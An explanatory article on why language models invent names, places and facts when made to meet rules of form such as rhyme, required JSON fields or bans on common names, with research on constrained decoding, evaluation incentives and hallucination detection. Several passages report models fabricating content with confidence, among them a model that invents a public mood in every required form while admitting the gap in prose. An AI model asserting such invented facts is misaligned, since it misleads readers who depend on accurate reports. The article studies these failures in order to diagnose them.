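# Why language models invent names and facts to fit rhyme and formatting rules

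## How a language model writes under a rule of form

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text to order, and the order often includes a rule about form: make it rhyme, fill in every box, list ten references in a given style. Sometimes the text keeps the rule and contains a person, a town or a journal that does not exist. Here is a constructed example; no model wrote it. Someone asks for a limerick about a real colleague, Denise, who audits the accounts and grew up in Leicester, and gets this:

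> Our auditor, patient Denise,  
> Checks the ledgers and gives them no peace.  
> She learned it, they say,  
> As a girl by the bay  
> In the old fishing port of Polreese.

The limerick works, but Polreese does not exist. The last line had to rhyme with "Denise" and "peace", which "Leicester" doesn't, so the model invented a port that does. Nobody will mind much on a leaving card, but in a staff profile the same line would be a false statement about a real woman.

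### Tokens and sampling

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, the model is given the phrase "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability to every possible next word: 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to every other word. The software then picks a word at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. A setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks less probable words. The loop runs until the model produces a special end marker.

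The context for each new word includes the user's request and everything the model has written so far. After "In the old fishing port of", the next word more or less has to be a name. Many current models write out some working before they answer, which gives them room to try a rhyme and drop it, but they produce that working by the same loop. Unless the model calls an outside tool such as a search engine, no step in the loop looks anything up or checks whether Polreese is on a map.

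A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. The software cuts the text into tokens and converts each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model can compute with. A common English word is usually a single token, while a rare or foreign one may take three or more. The model can therefore write a name that nobody has ever used as easily as an obscure real one, since it can assemble either from pieces.

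Tokens are pieces of spelling. Liao and Shi (2026) point out in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* that tokenizers divide words without regard to sound. English speakers divide "musical" as mu-si-cal, but a tokenizer may divide it as mus-ical. Spelling is also an unreliable guide to rhyme, since "night" rhymes with "kite" and "cough" does not rhyme with "tough".

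Models still learn a good deal about sound from text alone. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a simple classifier to predict a word's sounds from its embedding in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. The classifier was correct for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when they gave it random embeddings. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on sound ("an hour", "a university"). They fitted a classifier on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on the exceptions. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, it classified all 41 exceptions correctly.

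They also built artificial tokens that no model had met in training and varied only the component that carries the opening sound. The model's preference moved from "a" to "an" accordingly. This suggests that what a model has learned about sound can extend to words that are not in any dictionary, such as Polreese. That is an inference, though, because the experiment tested the first sound of a token, and a rhyme depends on the end of a word that may span several tokens.

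Rhyme is harder to detect in a model's internal activity. Liao and Shi collected 200 pairs of words that rhyme despite their spelling and 200 pairs that do not rhyme, then tested whether a classifier could separate them using that activity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was about 80% accurate at the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Splitting the words into single letters raised accuracy to 85%, which suggests that tokenization is part of the difficulty. But splitting did not reliably help when the researchers asked models directly whether two words rhyme. None of the models in these three studies had more than about eight billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to how well the largest current systems rhyme.

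### Four kinds of constraint

A surface constraint is a rule about the form of a text, such as "five lines, rhyming AABBA", that a reader can check without knowing whether the text is true. A content constraint is a rule about what the text may refer to, such as "journal articles only" or "published since 2021", and checking it requires finding the articles. A model can appear to meet a content constraint by printing "2023" after a title, even if no article with that title was ever published.

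Constraints also differ in whether the model can break them. A prompted constraint is a rule in the instructions, such as "do not use the letter e", and the model can break it. An enforced constraint is a rule that the sampling software applies, in this case by removing every token that contains an "e" before the model picks the next one. This distinction is independent of the previous one. A request for a limerick, for example, is a surface constraint and nearly always a prompted one.

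*Most Language Models can be Poets too* (Roush, Basu and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of getting a model to write without the letter "e": training it on books that avoid the letter, and filtering its vocabulary. The model was GPT-2, a small model from 2019. After five passes through the books it still broke the rule in 0.5% of cases, and after twenty passes in 0.3%. With the filter, the figure was zero. Training took the place of an instruction here, and a current model would follow such an instruction far better than GPT-2 could, but only the filter guarantees that the model never breaks the rule.

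Rhyme is much harder to enforce than spelling. Roush and colleagues built a rhyme filter using a pronouncing dictionary, but found that it was poorly suited to models that write in pieces of words, because the filter assumes that each step produces a whole word. A dictionary is also unlikely to list the pronunciation of an invented town. By contrast, software routinely enforces forms with required fields.

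One form can mix enforced rules with rules that the model only reads as instructions. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Structured outputs*, the company's system cannot enforce a minimum value for a number while the model is writing. If a developer asks for "at least 100", most of the company's helper libraries move the rule from the enforced part of the form to the field's description, where the model reads it as an instruction. Some of them also check the finished answer.

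Developers also train models to meet formal requirements, such as a keyword, a length or a format, because a program can check them easily. Jurafsky and Martin describe a method that rewards a model for meeting these requirements without judging whether the response is correct. One sample prompt is a question about whether the government made up the moon landing as propaganda, and the answer must contain "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe", any of which passes. Some of the reward therefore depends on form alone, but other parts of training do reward correct answers, so this does not show that models learn to prefer form to truth.

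### Constrained decoding on a form with two fields

Software enforces a form by constrained decoding, which blocks the tokens that a grammar or schema forbids at each step as the model generates text. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, call constrained decoding the dominant way to produce output that other programs will read, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for data.

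For example, a schema might require two text fields, "name" and "birthplace". The source document is a short staff note that mentions Denise and her job but not where she was born.

1. Before the model writes anything, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what.
2. At the start only an opening brace is legal. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as usual. The software sets the score of each illegal token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and samples from whatever is left.
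3. The label "name" comes next, because the grammar allows nothing else. Then a quotation mark opens, and inside it almost any text is legal. Here the model's own probabilities decide, and it writes "Denise".
4. The quotation mark closes. A closing brace would end the form, but it is still illegal, since the second field has not appeared. The software lets through a comma and then the label "birthplace".
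5. Another quotation mark opens, and again almost any text is legal: "Leicester", "Polreese", "unknown". When it closes, the brace becomes legal and the form can end.

As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the set of legal tokens depends on the text so far and changes at every step. The model therefore never writes an invalid beginning. The risk of invention arises at step 4, because the note gives no birthplace but the form requires an entry. In this schema the model could still write "unknown". If the field accepted only a date, or only a city from a fixed list, the model could leave the question unanswered only if the designer had added an escape value, which is a permitted entry such as null or "insufficient evidence".

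*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits the guarantee to what the decoder can emit. It does not cover what the model prefers or whether the result is correct, so a form with "Polreese" in it is still valid. Commercial systems do not always guarantee even validity. Anthropic lists exceptions for answers that reach the length limit and for safety refusals, which take precedence over the schema. A missing birthplace would not normally trigger a safety refusal.

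In the same documentation, Anthropic advises developers with overcomplicated schemas to make fields required where possible, because each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. It also limits a request to 16 fields that accept alternative types, such as "text or null". Both measures are meant to limit computation. But if a developer follows the advice without adding escape values, the model must fill every field, even when it lacks the information.

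Enforcing a format still has benefits. In Geng and colleagues' tests, models that worked from the prompt alone had the lowest rate of valid output, and constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4%, with gains even on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But arithmetic problems have answers, so this result doesn't show what happens when a field requires information that the source does not contain.

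If the model fills in "Polreese", the error is usually called hallucination, which Jurafsky and Martin define as generating factually incorrect text, especially text that invents people or facts. If the model writes that the note gives no birthplace, it is abstaining, which means responding that the answer is unknown or that the request cannot be met. Hallucination covers both errors that the form provoked and errors the model would have made in free prose.

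### Why names are easy to invent

When a rule requires a model to fill a slot and the model has no fact to put there, a proper noun is unusually convenient. This claim rests on reasoning about how names work, supported by research on human memory, rather than on measurements of language models.

A common noun refers to any member of a class, while a proper name picks out an individual, as Brédart notes in *The cognitive psychology and neuroscience of naming people* (2017). If a limerick rhymes "Denise" with a common noun such as "fleece", "lease" or "niece", the rest of it has to be about sheep, property or family. The name "Polreese" fits the rhyme without restricting the subject. Brennen (2000), in *On the Meaning of Personal Names*, describes an experiment showing that names carry little meaning for people too. Volunteers learned a surname and an occupation for each of 16 unfamiliar faces,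 and when they could recall only one of the two, it was nearly always the occupation. This held even for words that could be either, like Porter.

New names are also always possible. Brennen observes that adults keep meeting unfamiliar surnames all their lives but learn few new words for furniture or food. He asks the reader to complete "Denm—" as a surname. "Denmickle" is believable, though perhaps nobody has ever had that name, but a country other than Denmark beginning with those letters is absurd. By that measure, inventing a place name is riskier than inventing a surname. The risk of inventing a small fishing port probably falls between that of a surname and that of a country, since few people could list all the real ports.

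Brennen calls proper names "phonologically anarchic", which makes them useful to a writer of verse. English has a limited number of ordinary words that rhyme with "Denise", but anyone can coin a name that does. Names also carry hints of sex, nationality and class, which limits the choice. "Polreese" sounds plausible partly because many real place names in Cornwall begin with "Pol-". A model that has absorbed such patterns can invent names that look right for their setting, which makes the inventions harder to spot.

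Grammar does little to limit the choice of name either. Any name fits after "the old fishing port of", with no article to choose and no plural to match. Any name also fits in a box marked "birthplace" or in the author position of a reference.

The same looseness also lets in real names. "In a house by the harbour at Nice" would also have completed the limerick, since "Nice" rhymes with "Denise". Nice is a real place with a harbour, but the line would be no truer of a woman from Leicester, and someone checking only for invented towns would miss the error.

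## Telling a form-driven invention from an ordinary factual error

No map shows Polreese, but the same false name can have different causes. A form-driven invention is false or baseless content that appears under a constraint and disappears without it. An ordinary factual hallucination also appears in free prose, typically because the model lacks the fact, so loosening the rhyme scheme won't fix it. The wording of the text seldom reveals the cause, and the reliable way to find it is to run the request again.

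### Whether the request allowed fiction

The town of Polreese is an error in a tribute to Denise or a staff profile, but not in a comic limerick about a sailor from there, because whoever ordered the limerick wanted a made-up sailor. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that training should stop models from stating confident falsehoods except where that is appropriate, as when a user asks for fiction.

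A poem can mix fiction and assertion, so the verse form alone doesn't settle whether a detail may be invented. If a birthday poem says that Denise audits a dragon's hoard and grew up in the port of Polreese, a new colleague may well believe that the port exists, though nobody will believe in the dragon. It is therefore safer to judge each claim separately. Fiction is almost never allowed in forms and reference lists. One exception is when a developer asks for fifty sample customer records to test software and wants every name to be invented.

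### Whether the claim is true

The next step is to check the claim against something other than the text, because how convincing a line sounds is a poor guide to its accuracy, and a rhyme may even make it sound slightly truer. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, found that people rated unfamiliar sayings such as "Woes unite foes" as more accurate than versions without the rhyme ("Woes unite enemies"), although they found both equally easy to understand. In their follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the advantage shrank when they cautioned readers to judge sayings by their meaning, not their wording.

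The effect is small, and few people have studied it. In *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*, Tonković and Marković (2025) repeated the follow-up with 153 Croatian speakers. Rhyming proverbs scored 5.28 out of 7 for accuracy, compared with 5.04 for the same proverbs reworded without the rhyme. This time, telling people to attend only to the meaning did not remove the effect. All of these experiments used sayings about life and human behaviour, so they don't show how many readers would believe in Polreese.

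A web search can also mislead. In 2024 the software developer Simon Willison described a Google AI search summary that gave a release date for a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*. The summary came from a wiki of fans' ideas for films that do not exist. A better check is a source that would have to list the thing if it were real, such as a gazetteer, a library catalogue or a staff directory. The check should cover the whole claim, not only the name, because a real but wrong town such as Nice would otherwise pass.

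### Repeating the request without the rule

If the claim is false and the request did not allow fiction, the remaining step is to repeat the request without the rule of form, several times, and see whether the false claim survives. A fair comparison changes the rule and nothing else:

- The prose version asks for the same information. If it never asks where Denise grew up, a reply that leaves her hometown out is no evidence of honesty.
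- Each run starts a new conversation. A model that has already written "Polreese" has the word in its context and may simply repeat it.
- The constrained request gets the same number of runs. Sampling is random, so one false limerick beside one true paragraph could be luck.

Ten runs of each version are enough to reveal a large difference but not to rule out a rare error. A false town that appears in a quarter of prose replies still has about a 6% chance of appearing in none of the ten.

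| Under the rule of form | In free prose | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True, or an admission that the answer is unknown | Form-driven invention | Limerick: Polreese. Prose: Leicester. |
| False | False | Ordinary factual hallucination | Limerick: Polreese. Prose: Nottingham. |
| A real thing with altered details | The same thing with correct details | Distortion | Denise qualified in 2014, but the limerick has "twenty fifteen" to rhyme with "keen". |
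| True | True | No error | Both: Leicester. |

Test results often show both kinds of error. If a model names a false town in seven out of ten limericks and three out of ten prose paragraphs, it makes the error even without rhyme, but rhyme makes it more frequent. A report should therefore give both rates instead of assigning the error to a single category.

Distortion is easy to miss because part of the claim is true, as when a reference list cites a real article under the wrong journal. In May 2026, according to an editors' note that Willison reproduced, the New York Times corrected an article because a remark it attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI summary of his views presented as a quotation. Without the reporter's prompt, nobody can tell whether a request for a quotation caused the error.

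Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, applied the with-and-without comparison to forms. He gave thirteen models the same documents and question and changed only the answer format: free prose, a form with an escape value in every field, or a form that required an answer in every field. The documents deliberately omitted the answer. One type was a social media post with 12,400 likes and none of its replies, so any statement about what people had replied was an invention. A program could therefore score the forms by checking whether the model had filled them in. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 admitted the gap in nearly every prose reply but invented a public mood in every required form, which is why Usman calls the behaviour "not a knowledge failure". Several other models invented a mood in prose too, so for them the form was not the main cause.

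Usman also ran versions of the documents that did contain the evidence. Without that control, a model that refused every form would have looked honest. But *Padding to k* (2026) points out that the comparison is limited, because when a document contains nothing true to report, every filled slot must be an invention. Most real documents contain some of the answers, and the rate of invention on those could be quite different.

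### Denise's limerick, step by step

Suppose a personnel department wants a limerick for the staff page and gives the model three facts: Denise audits the accounts, she is patient, and she grew up in Leicester. The model returns the limerick with Polreese in it. The counts below are illustrative, and nobody ran this test.

1. People read a staff page for facts, so the request did not allow an invented hometown.
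2. No gazetteer lists Polreese, and the request itself says Leicester. The claim is false.
3. The department asks for ten more limericks in new conversations. Six contain a false hometown (Polreese, Nice and a few others), two fit "Leicester" into the middle of a line, and two leave the hometown out.
4. It asks for ten short prose profiles that include the hometown. All ten have Leicester.
5. It asks for ten five-line poems that include the hometown and do not rhyme. All ten have Leicester again.

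The invention is form-driven, and comparison with the unrhymed poems suggests that rhyme is the cause, because those poems are also verse and as short as a limerick.

Suppose the department never supplied the hometown. If the model places Denise in Nottingham, Derby or some other city in eight of the ten prose profiles, the error is an ordinary factual hallucination, and the fix is to supply the missing fact. If the model instead says in the prose profiles that the notes give no hometown, but still places her in Polreese in the limericks, the invention is form-driven.

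### Why a model guesses in plain prose

Kalai and colleagues set out to explain the kind of error in which the model writes "Nottingham" when no rhyme or formatting rule applies. They trace such errors to the first stage of training and to the way developers test models.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to match the statistics of a huge body of text. It learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur throughout the text. A private person's birthday follows no such pattern, so if the text never mentions it, the model has no basis for choosing one date over another.

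Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors by using the language model as a judge. They take a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random falsehoods, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes falsehoods, and the misclassification rate is how often it wrongly sorts a statement as valid or false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false responses. A question about a birthday has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is tiny. The term δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the training text never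 gives a birthday, the model may sort statements about it little better than chance. The misclassification rate is then close to one half, which puts the lower bound on the error rate close to 100%.

The second result estimates how common such facts are from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

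Even so, guessing isn't inevitable in a finished chatbot. Later training can move the model away from the statistics of its text, which makes δ large and the bound too weak to guarantee errors. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to evaluate models discourage developers from training them to admit ignorance. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is IFEval, in which programs check whether a model has followed its instructions, many of them about form. A model that declined to complete a required format because it lacked the facts would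 presumably fail such a test.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured this incentive on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions. The researchers then added a safeguard that had the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% to about 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A ranking by right answers alone would therefore place the version without the safeguard higher, even though it made three times as many errors. The share of right answers also fell for the other three models.

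This account fits Nottingham, a guess at a fact that the model lacks. It also fits the way guesses tend to look right on the surface, since surface patterns are what pretraining teaches best. In the 2026 article, three chatbots received the question "What does PGGB stand for?" and gave three wrong answers. Two of them, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", matched the initials exactly. (The with-and-without comparison would be no help there, because without the initials there is no question left to ask.)

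The account explains much less about how Leicester turns into Polreese. Leicester was in the request, so the rarity of the fact was not the problem, and the bounds are the same whether or not an answer has to rhyme. Tests that reward models for following a form might contribute, but Kalai and colleagues did not test that. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday as a two-digit day and month, only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They did not report a version without the format, so we can't tell from this example whether the format contributed.

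References are another awkward case, because they have been a prominent source of hallucinations even though they should be easy to get right. Authors publicise their work, so a typical article should appear in the training text many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges the problem and attributes it to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would.

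### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also get a fact wrong after repeatedly getting it right. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models a large set of trivia questions six times each and counted an answer as known only if all six attempts were right. They then asked the same questions after different introductions, such as a hesitant user's message, a story about two students taking a test, or an instruction to be accurate. The models got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known answers wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction. Asking for accuracy did not prevent these errors. Llama 3.1 8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but gave the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

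To check that the knowledge was there, the researchers nudged each model's internal activity towards the pattern that goes with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known answers, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never got right. That is decent support for the distinction, though most of the errors in both groups remained.

This result is a reason for caution about the comparison, not evidence that rules of form cause errors, since none of the introductions demanded a rhyme or a format. Some known answers go wrong after almost any change of wording, so if Leicester is missing from one limerick in ten, the rhyme may not be the cause. The ten unrhymed poems also help to check this, because they change the wording of the request without adding a rhyme. If they contain as many false towns as the limericks, the rhyme is not the cause.

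### Whether an uncertainty detector would catch Polreese

Several methods for detecting hallucinations look for signs of uncertainty in the model. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) try to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They ask the model the same question about ten times, group the answers by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero.

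Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method scored a wrong answer higher than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure that also counts differences in wording. It does not catch errors that the model makes consistently.

Running the method on whole limericks would not work well, because everything in a limerick changes from one run to the next, including the harmless jokes. If few plausible towns rhyme with "Denise", the model might also name Polreese every time, and that consistency would be mistaken for certainty. A form field with few permitted values carries the same risk.

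Farquhar and colleagues have a procedure for longer texts that suits form-driven names better. They split the text into separate claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the original model those questions afresh. "She grew up in Polreese" would become "Where did Denise grow up?", and the new answer doesn't have to rhyme. This amounts to the with-and-without comparison, as long as the question comes with the department's notes.

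The score could still mislead. Suppose three fresh answers all give Leicester and the original claim gives Polreese. With three answers in one group and one in another, the entropy is about 0.56, on a scale from 0 for full agreement to 1.39 for four different answers. Polreese would get a middling score because the model repeats the right answer. Comparing the original claim directly with the fresh answers would expose the error. This example is inferred from how the method works, since the researchers tested it on 150 claims from prose biographies and not on verse.

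A model's confidence is not a reliable sign that its answer is right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) examined errors that small and mid-sized open models made on questions they could answer, and measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy. In the main results, between 10% and 40% of the errors had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so a detector that relied on uncertainty would have missed them.

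### When breaking the rule is itself called hallucination

Some researchers use "hallucination" for a failure to do what the user asked. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, define intent hallucination as leaving out or misreading part of a request, whether or not the facts are right. In one of their examples, GPT-4o receives a request for three Spanish explorers who sailed around the world, and its list includes Ferdinand Magellan, who was born in Portugal. They count this as factually accurate but hallucinated. (Magellan in fact died in the Philippines, partway round.)

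Their benchmark also includes poems with strict rules, such as four stanzas in which every line has exactly seven words. To score a response, they break the request into separate requirements and give each a weight. They then divide the combined weight of the requirements the response meets by the total weight and multiply by ten.

This usage can reverse how Denise's limerick is judged. If the request was only for a rhyming limerick about Denise the auditor, the version with Polreese meets every requirement and scores well. A version that kept Leicester but lost the rhyme would count as an intent hallucination, even though everything in it was true.

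The two usages overlap when the model invents missing material. Hao and colleagues removed an article from some requests and checked whether the model wrote about it anyway, much as Usman did with missing replies. But a hallucination rate from one kind of study can't be substituted for a rate from the other. The digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield, whom Willison quoted in September 2025, complained that the word "hallucination" has become nearly worthless because people now apply it to any error or imperfect summary.

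## Testing for invented words and names in verse and fiction

Nobody appears to have compared how often language models invent people and places in rhymed text and in prose about the same facts. Studies of machine verse mostly measure its quality. *POEMetric* (Li, Wang and Wilkinson, 2026), for example, had 30 models write 6,090 English poems in fixed forms such as the sonnet and the limerick, and scored them on ten scales, from form and theme to emotional resonance. None of the scales covers whether the people and places in a poem exist. The available evidence is therefore about related questions: how poets choose names, how models coin words to rhyme, what happens when models are barred from using familiar names, and whether a literary style makes answers less accurate.

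### Names chosen for their sound

Poets were choosing names for their sound long before language models did. The first line of a limerick traditionally introduces a person and ends with a place name, which sets the rhyme for lines two and five. Edward Lear, who popularised the form in the nineteenth century, wrote about a young person of Smyrna whose grandmother threatened to burn her. Smyrna was a real city, but it matters to the story only because it rhymes with "burn her". Nantucket has probably remained common in limericks because it rhymes with "bucket".

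A clerihew is a four-line comic biography whose first line ends with a real person's name, and the writer may invent facts to rhyme with it. Edmund Clerihew Bentley's "Sir Humphry Davy / Abominated gravy", for example, makes a claim about a real chemist for the sake of a rhyme. Readers who know the form don't take the claim as fact, but someone who read it in an encyclopedia might.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *There Once Was a Really Bad Poet*, built the limerick habit into software. Their generator, LimGen, uses GPT-2 to write the lines but picks the last word of each line by explicit rules. It starts with lines two to five, and favours end words that are close in meaning to a topic the user supplies, such as "money". The end word of line one comes last, and the rule for it is much shorter:

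p(y₁ | y₅) ∝ [y₁ rhymes with y₅] × [y₁ is a person's name]

Here y₁ and y₅ are the end words of lines one and five, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rule has no term for meaning, so any name that rhymes is as good as any other. One of LimGen's poems about money has a greedy man called Todd, whose name rhymes with "fraud" and "cod". Wang and colleagues explain that fixing the name in advance would have limited the choice of rhymes for the other lines. Their rule only shows what makes a name useful to the designers of a limerick program. LimGen could pick only names already in its vocabulary, so it could not have coined Polreese.

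Rhyming dictionaries also list names, though the number of surnames varies. Oxford University Press's *New Oxford Rhyming Dictionary* (2013) covers over 45,000 words, including proper names and place names. John Murray Press's *Chambers Rhyming Dictionary* includes place names, first names and famous people. Neither publisher's description mentions ordinary surnames.

The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which researchers often use to detect rhyme by computer, contains many surnames. In *Evaluation and collection of proper name pronunciations online*, Font Llitjós and Black describe a list of 56,000 names in the dictionary, including the 50,000 most frequent surnames in an old set of US directory listings. Version 0.6 of the dictionary has 127,069 entries, according to the documentation of NLTK, a software library for processing language. If that version includes the whole list, names make up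 about 44% of its entries, although some, such as Baker, are also ordinary words. Font Llitjós and Black also cite user studies in which about 15% of the dictionary's pronunciations of names were unacceptable.

A model trained on a lot of verse could plausibly have learned to end a line with whatever name rhymes. But the history of the limerick can't show how often a model does this, or whether it would do so when the request supplies the true name.

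### Invented words in Greek rhyme

Models sometimes coin words when they have to rhyme. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, gave three models 26 requests for short poems in Modern Greek. A typical request was for four lines about love with a particular type of rhyme. The type determined which of the last three syllables was stressed, and often set other conditions too. For example, a "rich" rhyme must repeat the consonant before the stressed vowel, while a "pure" rhyme must not.

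Each request ran once without a rhyme checker and once with one. The checker worked in a loop:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A program divides the rhyming words into syllables, finds the stress from the written accents and converts the spelling into sounds.
3. The program compares the sounds with the type of rhyme in the request.
4. If a pair fails, the program reports the fault to the model, for instance that the stress falls on the wrong syllable. The model then tries again, up to a limit of 15 attempts.

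| Model | Valid poems without the checker | Valid poems with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.8% (1 of 26) | 73.1% (19 of 26) |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 42.3% (11 of 26) |
| Claude 4.5 | 0% | 34.6% (9 of 26) |

The figures without the checker look worse than they are, because a poem failed if any detail of the rhyme was wrong. Claude 3.7 once paired *skliró* ("hard") with *thisavró* ("treasure"), which rhyme but are not the pure rhyme requested, because both words have an "r" before the final vowel. Other failures were more basic, such as when Claude 4.5 offered *agapó* ("I love") and *xéro* ("I know"), which do not rhyme at all.

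Models also have trouble with rhyme in other languages, though Greek is a hard case because they are trained on much less of it than of English. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) compared language models with a dedicated rhyme-finding program on poems in seven languages, and no model came close to the program in any of them. Li and colleagues used a program to check metre and rhyme in English, and even the better models scored only about 0.5 out of 1. All three models in the Greek study are more than a year old, so current ones may do considerably better.

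Some of the Greek poems contained words that do not exist. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina divide these into plausible coinages and nonsense:

| Word | Gloss |
|---|---|
| *pyrafí* | "Fire-coloured", on the model of *chrysafí*, "gold-coloured" |
| *aioniména* | Roughly "eternalised" |
| *thárrama* | A blend of *thárros* ("courage") and *chárama* ("dawn") |
| *tsínglo*, *skámboune* | Nonsense, though both sound like Greek |

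They also list *agéri*, which is only a misspelling of the word for "breeze". GPT-4o was the most cautious model, with fewer coinages and almost no nonsense. Claude 4.5 was the boldest, and most of its inventions were plausible.

Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina's results don't support their conclusion that more invention went with better performance in the loop. Claude 4.5 invented the most and had the lowest validity with the checker, below the cautious GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 had the highest validity, but they don't report how often it invented words. The gap between Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o is only two poems, which is too small to show that invention is a handicap. Claude 4.5's poems with coinages may still have passed more often than its other poems, but the paper doesn't give that breakdown.

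They also suggest that a strict checker pushes capable models to coin words when they can't find ordinary words that fit. The loop's design makes this more plausible. As they describe it, the checker tests sound and stress but doesn't compare words against a dictionary, so *tsínglo* can pass as easily as a real word. If one of the 15 attempts contains a coinage that fits, the loop stops and keeps it.

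Testing this would take a count of invented words per poem, and the study has no such count. It also has no unrhymed condition, because removing the checker removes the feedback but leaves the request for rhyme in place. A comparison by difficulty would have helped too. With the checker, the simplest requests produced valid poems at least 83% of the time, while one of the most complicated combinations never did. If a shortage of rhymes causes invention, the complicated requests should contain more invented words. (The breakdown is rough in any case: it gives GPT-4o a validity of 90.9% on six simple requests, which is not a possible share of six.)

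The study therefore shows that models sometimes invent words while trying to rhyme, but not that rhyme makes them do it more often. It also covers only words, not names. A poet can call a sunset *pyrafí* without making a false claim, and a Greek reader can see that the word is new. Polreese in a staff profile is false, and it is harder to spot because almost any plausible string could be a name. Even *tsínglo*, which fails as an ordinary word, would work as the name of a village.

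### Character names under a ban

The best measurements of invented names come from prose fiction. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) set out to stop models from reusing the same few character names, such as Elara and Elias. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Most stories had to include five pictured or listed items in a fixed order. Another model extracted the characters, 57,878 of whom had proper names.

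One of the eight strategies they compared was a ban. Each model received a list of the 20 names it used most often and an instruction not to use them. The ban is a prompted surface constraint. The researchers looked up each character's first name in an official list of real names for the language of the story:

| Story language | No rule | "Avoid clichéd names" | Ban on 20 names | Choice among candidates |
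|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.2% | 45.6% | 20.2% | 43.7% |
| Spanish | 65.0% | 62.6% | 26.8% | 53.8% |
| French | 75.7% | 80.6% | 41.3% | 68.6% |
| German | 42.7% | 42.2% | 8.7% | 41.9% |

The percentages are the shares of characters whose names appear in the list. Under the ban, the share fell by more than half in English and Spanish, and to less than a tenth in German. Models also began repeating other names. Google's Gemma 3 27B used "Hemlock" 44 times. The most common name changed from "Elara" to "Zog" for one Qwen model, and from "Elias" to "Veyra" for Ministral 3 14B.

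Meta's Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently. Without any rule, it used proper names in only 12% of its stories. When it received the list of banned names, it began naming characters freely and used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times. Under another strategy, each model wrote the story with placeholders and filled in the names afterwards. The share of Llama's characters with proper names then rose from 17% to 91%, and it used "Kaidën" 61 times. The placeholders made the model supply a name where it would otherwise have written "the detective".

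The figures in the table overstate the amount of invention because an unlisted name may still be real. The German list contains only children born in Berlin in 2023, so it may well lack names common among older Germans. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe some unlisted names as fantasy coinages, but one of these, Eira, is an established Welsh name. Comparing percentages within one language helps because the list stays the same. However, a ban on common names pushes models towards rare ones, and rare real names are the most likely to be missing from a short list.

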